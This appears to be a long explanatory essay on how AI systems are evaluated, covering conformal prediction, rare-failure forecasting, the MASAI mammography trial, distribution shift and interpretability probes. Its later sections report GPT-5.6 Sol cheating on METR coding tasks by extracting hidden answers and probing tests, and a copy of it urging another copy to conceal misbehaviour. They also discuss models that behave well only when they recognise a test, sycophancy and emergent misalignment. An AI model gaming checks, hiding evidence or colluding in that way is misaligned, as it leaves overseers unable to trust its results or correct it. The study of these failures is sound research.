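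The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 200 emails is equally probable. Independent random draws from one source satisfy this condition. It fails if the new email comes from a new client with an unusual way of writing dates, or from a month when the company changed the model.

Coverage is also an average over all emails. About 15% of the office worker's emails mention several meetings. If the sets contained the right date for only 62% of these and 95% of the rest, overall coverage would still be 90%. The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for emails where the set contains a single date, which are the ones she would most like to leave unchecked. She can calculate a separate threshold for each group she cares about, but each group then needs at least nine held-out emails of its own, because no threshold can guarantee 90% with fewer. The 90% is also an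 average over possible held-out samples. With 199 held-out emails, the true coverage of her particular threshold could easily be 2 points higher or lower.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A commercial model may handle billions of requests a day, while a typical safety test has hundreds or thousands. If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, the rule of three puts its failure rate on such requests below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to 300 failures in 100,000 such requests.

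Recording each test as a pass or a fail loses information, because a model that refuses a request today may comply once in a million attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) made forecasts using each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Otherwise they have to sample many answers to estimate it.

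They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that if Q is the highest elicitation probability among n requests, −log Q should shrink by about the same factor each time n becomes ten times larger. Suppose the highest probability is 1 in 10⁸ among 100 requests and 1 in 10⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the highest probability will be 1 in 100 among 10,000 requests and 1 in 10 among 100,000. Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest values in each test and extended it to larger n.

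One test of the forecasts used 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used results from at most 1,000 requests to predict the results for up to 90,000. The models were 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude. The predicted risk of the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all settings. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests.

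The forecasts' average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of roughly 3,000. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was under 0.02. A developer should therefore treat a forecast as a warning that a failure may appear at scale, and be wary of using a forecast to rule one out.

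Most of the tests also looked for one exact sentence, although a model can reveal the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time. Rare failures can also become likely over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

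The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption is false, and attackers will change their requests once they see which ones fail. The researchers suggest building tests from past usage or a small beta release, and updating the forecast while the model is in use.

### A randomised trial of an opaque system

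Tests on stored examples show what a model outputs, but not whether using it makes people better off. A randomised trial can show whether a new drug helps patients even if nobody knows how the drug works. Researchers in Sweden used the same method to test a learned system for breast cancer screening in the MASAI trial.

In standard European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial invited women at four sites in south-western Sweden and randomly assigned them to standard screening or to screening supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara gave each examination in the second group a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with Transpara marking suspicious areas for them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström,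 Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers that screening found, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the final results.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
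| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Because the women were randomly assigned to groups, differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. A difference in detection this large would occur by chance in only about two in a thousand trials.

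The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers are often more aggressive, and radiologists missed some of them at screening. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that AI support would not increase the rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial met its target.

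The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without, and if AI support made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 41% of the time. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

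There is better evidence that sensitivity rose. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of 355 in the standard-screening group (73.8%), a statistically significant difference. But while screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Some of the remaining 65 extra cancers may be ones that standard screening would have found in a later round, and some may never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises the sensitivity figure but leads to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the MASAI analyses measured such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

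The trial tested Transpara together with a rule for assigning readers and a group of moderately to highly experienced radiologists, all using one type of mammography device in one country. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening. Whether those regions will get the same results depends on how much these conditions matter.

Evidence about other systems suggests that the mammography device can matter a lot. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a different commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss sites. With one threshold for all devices, the system flagged 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE devices but only 65.7% on a Philips device. The overall figure of 83.8% hid the difference, just as average coverage can hide a badly served group in conformal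 prediction. A separate threshold for the Philips device raised the share flagged there to 77.1%. The Philips estimates are rough because that group had only 35 cancers. The study also simulated the system working alone, whereas radiologists made the decisions in MASAI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites also required a new threshold.

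The software changes too. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 had been available to clinics for about a year by the time the final results appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Version 1.7 gave its highest risk score to 642 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Version 2.1 gave it to 689, adding 58 cancers but dropping 11. Among 200 interval cancers, the totals were almost identical, at 90 and 89, but version 2.1 had added 23 cancers and dropped 24.

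This comparison is good evidence that version 2.1 ranks cancers at least as well as version 1.7, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Repeating MASAI for every version is impractical because such a trial takes almost five years from the first participant to the final results.

### Testing every change

Larsen and colleagues' comparison is a large example of regression testing, in which developers rerun stored cases after every change and look for any that have started to fail. Programmers did this long before learned systems existed, because repairs often break something else. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. A clean record from before a repair is therefore weak evidence about the program afterwards.

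The office worker could keep her 400 checked emails, add every email that the model later gets wrong, and run the whole collection whenever she edits the prompt or the company updates the model. A paired test, like the one for comparing prompts, can then show whether the change made the results worse. She shouldn't insist on a perfect score, because a model that gets each of 400 emails right 99% of the time, independently, will get them all right in only 1.8% of runs. If an email fails, it makes more sense to run it several times and compare its failure rate with its rate before the change. Once she adds the later failures, the collection is no longer a random sample, so she can't use it with the rule of three to estimate the error rate on new emails.

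A stored collection of problems can't include ones that nobody has met. Companies therefore often release a new version to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a new version has a serious fault that appears independently in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A first stage of 3,000 conversations has a 26% chance of revealing it, and a second stage of 30,000 has a 95% chance. The company would expect to find the fault after a handful of failures. If it had released the version to everyone at once, ten million conversations would have produced about 1,000 failures.

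If the stage of 30,000 users produces no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, so a next stage of 300,000 should produce at most about 30 failures. This holds only if the early users resemble the later ones, which is a reason to choose the early users at random instead of asking for volunteers. If the company keeps a random group on the old version at the same time, it has a small randomised trial.

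Testing also depends on someone noticing the failures. A fault that pleases users, like GPT-4o's sycophancy, or one that takes months to cause harm can pass through every stage of a release without anyone counting it as a failure.

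## How a reliable pattern stops holding

A model can pass a well-designed test and still fail later, because the pattern the test measured holds only under certain conditions. Engineers call it distribution shift when the conditions of use differ from those of the test. The British navy's conditions changed in a similar way when it switched from lemons to limes as its protection against scurvy. Failures can also occur because a company replaced the model without changing its name, or because the model raised its score without doing the task or behaved differently when it recognised a test.

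### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They then tested it on new images from those two hospitals and on images from Indiana. They measured its AUC, the chance that the network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on the new images from the two training hospitals but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

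The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A network could therefore raise its score by recognising which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to do this, and it was right for over 99.9% of images from these two hospitals.

A rough calculation shows how well this shortcut works. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the others. If someone picks one image of each kind at random, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH about 73% of the time. Both come from the same hospital another 25% of the time. A rule that ignores the patient's lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image orders the first group of pairs correctly and the second group correctly half the time, by chance. Its AUC is therefore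 about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

They also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one, the network's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is stronger evidence for the shortcut than the original drop, which is based on only 39 pneumonia images from Indiana.

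Networks built to detect COVID-19 had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from another source. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests how the source of an X-ray might affect the image. Very ill patients lie down for an X-ray while others stand, and a COVID-19 ward may have its own machine. Cropping the images to the lungs did not solve the problem.

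There was a warning sign in the data from the first hospitals. Zech and colleagues' network scored 0.931 on the combined data, but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when they scored each hospital separately. If a model's combined score is well above its score in every group, part of its success comes from telling the groups apart.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The hospital shortcut raised the test score, so a network that ignored it would have looked worse. Models with the same score can also behave differently under new conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source.

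One example is a forecast made early in an epidemic. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.3. A β of 1.3 with a D of 1 fits the data perfectly, as does a β of 0.35 with a D of 20. But in the standard model, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 58% with the second. More case counts from the same early weeks would not show which pair is right, because both pairs predict the same counts.

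A held-out test has the same limitation. It compares models only on examples like those in the training data, so models can get the same score even if they would behave differently on other kinds of examples. Adding test examples from the same source makes the scores more precise but doesn't reveal that difference.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted whether it would be among the best on pixelated ones. Networks that detect eye disease showed a similar pattern, with accuracy varying more on images from a type of camera absent from the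 training data. The evidence from a network for skin conditions was weaker, since chance could explain most of the variation between skin types.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) later proposed measuring the problem by counting how many distinct models a developer can train that all fit the data. A high count means the data are far from determining a single solution. As a remedy, the paper suggests using information about the task beyond the training examples.

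Disagreement between copies is a useful warning, and a developer can measure it without knowing the right answers. The average pair of the 50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs, but on 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Agreement is less informative, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut. Customers of a commercial model usually can't run this check, because they have access to only one copy.

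### A new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model to warn hospital staff about sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in independent tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

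*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the poor results. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score partly reflects what the doctors have noticed, and hospitals differ in how early they prescribe. Another is that Epic had compared the model's predictions with labels that did not come from clinical criteria.

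Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second is trained on each hospital's records. Epic reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86 for the second version at three sites. Wong and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and measured 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's figures for the second version therefore held up well, although the comparison left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

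A good AUC still did not make the alerts work the same way everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. The usefulness of an alert also depends on how common sepsis is. In Oregon, 6.4% of the visits in the comparison involved sepsis. The chosen threshold caught 60% of these and wrongly flagged 12% of the others, so about 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In a hospital where only 1.8% of visits involve sepsis, the same two rates would give

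0.60 × 0.018 / (0.60 × 0.018 + 0.12 × 0.982) ≈ 8%.

Staff would see about 11 false alarms for every true one, instead of about three, even though the model told the two groups apart as well as before.

Before any patient depends on the model, a hospital can find this out by running it for a few months without showing clinicians the scores, then comparing the scores with what happened to the patients. It can then set its own threshold. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally.

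### A different model under the same name

A pattern can also stop holding because the model changes, even if the setting stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on identical prompts. When asked to think step by step and say whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%.

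Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that every number tested in the first version of the study was prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so neither could do the task. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). Fine-tuning can easily change the behaviour without removing the capability.

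The 84.0% comes from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, but it does not refute the criticism. Chen and colleagues chose the composites at random, and roughly 95% of composites in that range have a factor below 30. The critics had deliberately left out these easier cases. The March version may have recognised them and guessed "prime" for the rest.

Both sides found that the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. In March, the instruction had raised accuracy on the revised test from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it made almost no difference, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. A user's prompt that relied on the instruction no longer worked, regardless of what the model could still do.

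More recent evidence comes from two companies that moved their own products to new models. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tripathi, Nema and colleagues describe adjusting the prompts of a database search tool until it passed all its tests on an early version of GPT-4. With the same prompts, the tool passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely and inferred less, so a question about a trend "over time" no longer produced results sorted by date. More explicit prompts brought the pass rate back to 100%.

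Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, had less trouble when they tried a customer-service prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku on 11 other models. Two could not keep to the required output format, and a third needed extra examples in the prompt. But six clearly answered more questions correctly than the old model, and rewriting the prompt for one of these six did not clearly improve its results. Some of these models are much stronger than Claude 3 Haiku, which may have made up for a prompt that suited them less well.

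An update can also introduce new errors even when the model's average score improves. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. No single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would go wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of these reversals when the overall improvement was small.

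Customers may not know that a model has been updated. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to models in *Silent Updates* (2026). All nine offer identifiers for particular versions, but only five document a way to stay on a fixed version, and only two publish a central list showing which version each general model name currently points to. None gives outsiders enough information to check that the model they are using is the one in the company's safety reports. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

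The best protection is to use a fixed version where one exists and to rerun a stored set of prompts regularly. Results can still change with a fixed version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. The reruns also need a baseline for how often answers change without an update. When Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers changed in one case and 7.0% in another, so a few changed answers are not evidence of an update.

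### When the score becomes the target

A score is a good guide to ability only while the main way to raise it is to do the task. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a set of hard programming tasks, and a program checks its answers with hidden tests. If the model also finds a way to pass the tests on 40% of the remaining tasks without solving them, its score rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 58%. The score has nearly doubled, although the model is no better at programming. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people or training processes optimize for it.

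METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

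GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it submitted work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
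|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules gives the true figure. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and the result is far outside the range the tasks can measure. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on test results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

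A large gap between the estimates and a high score on tasks where the model's working shows no plausible solution are both warning signs, but they depend on someone finding the cheating. METR's usual rule counts cheating attempts as failures only when they are detected, so a model that cheated more skilfully would get a higher score.

### When a model recognises a test

Training rewards a model for how it behaves in situations that developers can observe. A model that behaves well only when it seems to be under test can therefore receive the same rewards as one that behaves well everywhere. This form of underspecification is harder to deal with because the two models behave differently only when they don't seem to be under test.

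METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. It did not say how often this occurred or show that the model behaved better as a result, and the model still cheated fairly openly. METR found this openness somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would be more worried by a later model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported to METR suggest a tendency to avoid detection, including some in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

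More tests of the same kind don't help if the model can recognise them, because tests and real conversations are then no longer exchangeable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations, recognises 99% of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. It will misbehave in only 0.05% of tests. A run of 1,000 tests has about a 61% chance of showing no failures, and the rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.3%. A run of 10,000 tests would probably show about five failures, which would make the estimate more precise but still about 100 times too low.

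Developers can look for signs that a model recognises a test in the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR had access to this reasoning and credits OpenAI with not training against it, since doing so could teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers can also build tests from real conversations and compare the results with how the model behaves in monitored use. A large difference would be a strong warning, but a small one would be less informative if the model could also recognise the monitoring.

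### What broader testing can catch

Monitoring works best when a pattern stops holding because the setting or the model has changed. Anyone with a set of checked cases can then compare results from before and after the change, without knowing how the model works.

Broader testing can also expose shortcuts and underspecification, if it includes a condition that matters. Testing on X-rays from a third hospital exposed the pneumonia network's shortcut, and testing on pixelated photographs exposed underspecification in the 50 image-recognition networks. Partial knowledge of the mechanism helps testers choose which conditions to vary, as it did with Durand and Lesley's propellers. Once Zech and colleagues suspected that their network was recognising hospitals, they could test the idea with data they already had.

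Cheating on a measure is harder to catch from outside. Reviewers can deal with crude cheating by reading the model's working, closing known loopholes and writing new tasks. But if the model cheats in a way they miss, they will see only a good score.

Understanding the mechanism would help most when a model can detect tests, because good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Monitoring may still reveal failures in ordinary use, but only after they happen. Developers would need more than monitoring to rule out failures that are hidden or too harmful to wait for. They would need to know what inside the model produces its good behaviour during a test, and whether that also operates when the model treats the situation as real.

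## Whether looking inside gives better control

Developers who want to know what produces a model's good behaviour can look inside it by recording its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes a text. Anyone who can do this can also write prompts, fine-tune the model and run ordinary tests, so an internal method gives better control only if it adds something to these methods. Researchers have compared the two approaches on several tasks, with different results.

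### Three ways to use activations

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results to predict whether a text has some property. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers then try to match these features to concepts. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed set of numbers, to change what it writes.

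Difference-in-means, one of the methods that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested in *AxBench*, can both detect a concept and steer a model towards it. Suppose a layer has only two neurons (real layers have thousands). Their activations average 3 and 1 on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, and 1 and 2 on other texts. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A new text with activations of 4 and 1 scores 4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7, so it is probably about the bridge, while a text with activations of 1 and 3 scores −1. To steer, a researcher adds the direction to the activations. This moves an average text on another subject from (1, 2) to (3, 1), the average for texts about the bridge, so the model may start to write about it.

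Probes and difference-in-means need labelled examples, so researchers have to know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, and researchers hoped that these features would reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, of which about 11 are active at each token.

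### Steering against prompting

Wu and colleagues compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. A separate test measured how well each method detected which texts contained the concept, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

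| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words in the text | Not tested | 0.914 |

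Prompting steered the models more than five times as well as the sparse autoencoder. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the sparse autoencoder stayed at about 0.17. Making larger changes to the activations did not close the gap, because it made the models worse at following the instruction.

Part of the sparse autoencoder's poor result came from its labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels, which a language model wrote, tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled the features using forum posts that people had already tagged with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag, kept the 50 best matches and chose a suitable strength for each. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning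 in *AxBench*.

Steering still did not match prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. Keeping only the best matches also favors the sparse autoencoder, because it may have no good feature for the concept a user wants. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products. A developer who can say what she wants in words should try a prompt first.

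Steering may do better when the unwanted behaviour is simple and examples are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) mentions a study in which switching off features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), though the study covered only this one example.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Editing a fact changes the weights, so it might seem to depend on knowing where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, which works as follows:

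1. **Run the prompt normally.** Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. **Damage the input.** Random noise added to the words "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%.
3. **Restore one part.** The researchers copy the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the normal run into the damaged one. If the probability recovers to 46.2%, those layers have restored half of what the noise removed.

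"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether knowing where a language model stores a fact helps in changing it. The researchers located facts by causal tracing, which corrupts the model's input, restores the original activations at chosen layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine layers. If location mattered, edits should have worked best where restoring the activations had recovered the most probability. But the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there.

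Edits to every layer tested except the last achieved over 96% of the possible improvement on average, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. The experiment shows that a developer can override a fact by editing many different layers, including ones where the model doesn't seem to store it. She can find a good layer by trying several and keeping the best. Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the task closer to causal tracing. In one, tracing helped predict success, but always editing the same layer still worked better than choosing layers from the tracing results.

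Causal tracing may be too crude to find what an editor needs, and GPT-J is an old model. A better account of how models use facts might still help with the ripple effects that current edits miss.

### Monitoring with probes

Internal methods look better at detection in *AxBench*, where difference-in-means and linear probes slightly outperformed asking a language model whether the concept was present. But the test was fairly easy, since a method that just counted words came close.

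In a harder test at Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on a Gemma 2 model to detect requests with harmful intent, then tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question. A linear probe reached an AUC of over 0.999 on the new data. The researchers had expected a probe that used only a few features of a sparse autoencoder to generalise better, since it would have less chance to learn shortcuts. Probes using about 20 features fit the training data but did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks.

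This compared two internal methods, so it is evidence against sparse autoencoders but little evidence about internal methods in general. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found that adding them to simpler probes gave no consistent improvement. One reason may be that sparse autoencoders miss most of the features in a model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and the sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

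To find out whether internals help, researchers have to compare probes with monitors that read the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared them at detecting conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on realistic data unlike their training examples, about the same as medium-sized language models acting as monitors. The probes needed far less computation because they reused activations the monitored model had already calculated. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes did better than larger models, including GPT-4o mini, at detecting harmful prompts.

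A probe that takes little compute is most useful as a first filter. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a probe flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the others. It flags about 10,100 conversations, including 90 dangerous ones. A monitor that takes more compute can then check only the flagged conversations, using about 1% of the compute it would need for the full million. The ten dangerous conversations that the probe missed never reach the second monitor.

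*GateWatch* (2026) reports that Google and Anthropic have both explored using probes to detect misuse and jailbreaks in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that probes often detect risks earlier than classifiers that read text.

A high AUC doesn't show that a probe detects what it was meant to detect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a probe with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content, much as the pneumonia network was partly identifying hospitals. It also cites earlier work in which a monitor with an AUC of 0.94 made an agent less successful when people used its warnings to intervene. Probes need the same tests on new data and in real use as any other learned system. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* leaves open whether probes can detect dangers that no monitor could find in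 the text, so their established advantage is that they take little compute.

### A feature behind emergent misalignment

The best evidence that a model's internals can help explain a fault comes from emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for its cause by comparing GPT-4o before and after such training. Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, they recorded which features became more active on 44 test prompts, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that increased most. Ten of these produced misaligned answers in the original model when strengthened and reduced them in the fine-tuned models when weakened.

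Wang and colleagues named the most powerful feature "toxic persona", after the kinds of text that activated it most. Steering the feature changed the models' behaviour in both directions, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The feature also separated the misaligned models they analysed from the aligned ones. In some cases its activation rose before tests of the models' answers showed anything wrong, which is an advantage over those tests.

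The advantage is less clear for repair. Wang and colleagues could also remove the measured misalignment without using the feature, by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. That repair may be incomplete, since Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that reappeared with unusual prompts even after training on 10,000 good answers. A developer could check whether the feature is still active on such prompts, but researchers would have to test whether this finds hidden misalignment better than using the prompts alone. Clues were also visible without examining activations, since some reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers wrote about having a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

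Later work supports the explanation but shows how much interpretation it requires. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in every misaligned model it examined. But most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment, and the researchers had to sort through them by hand.

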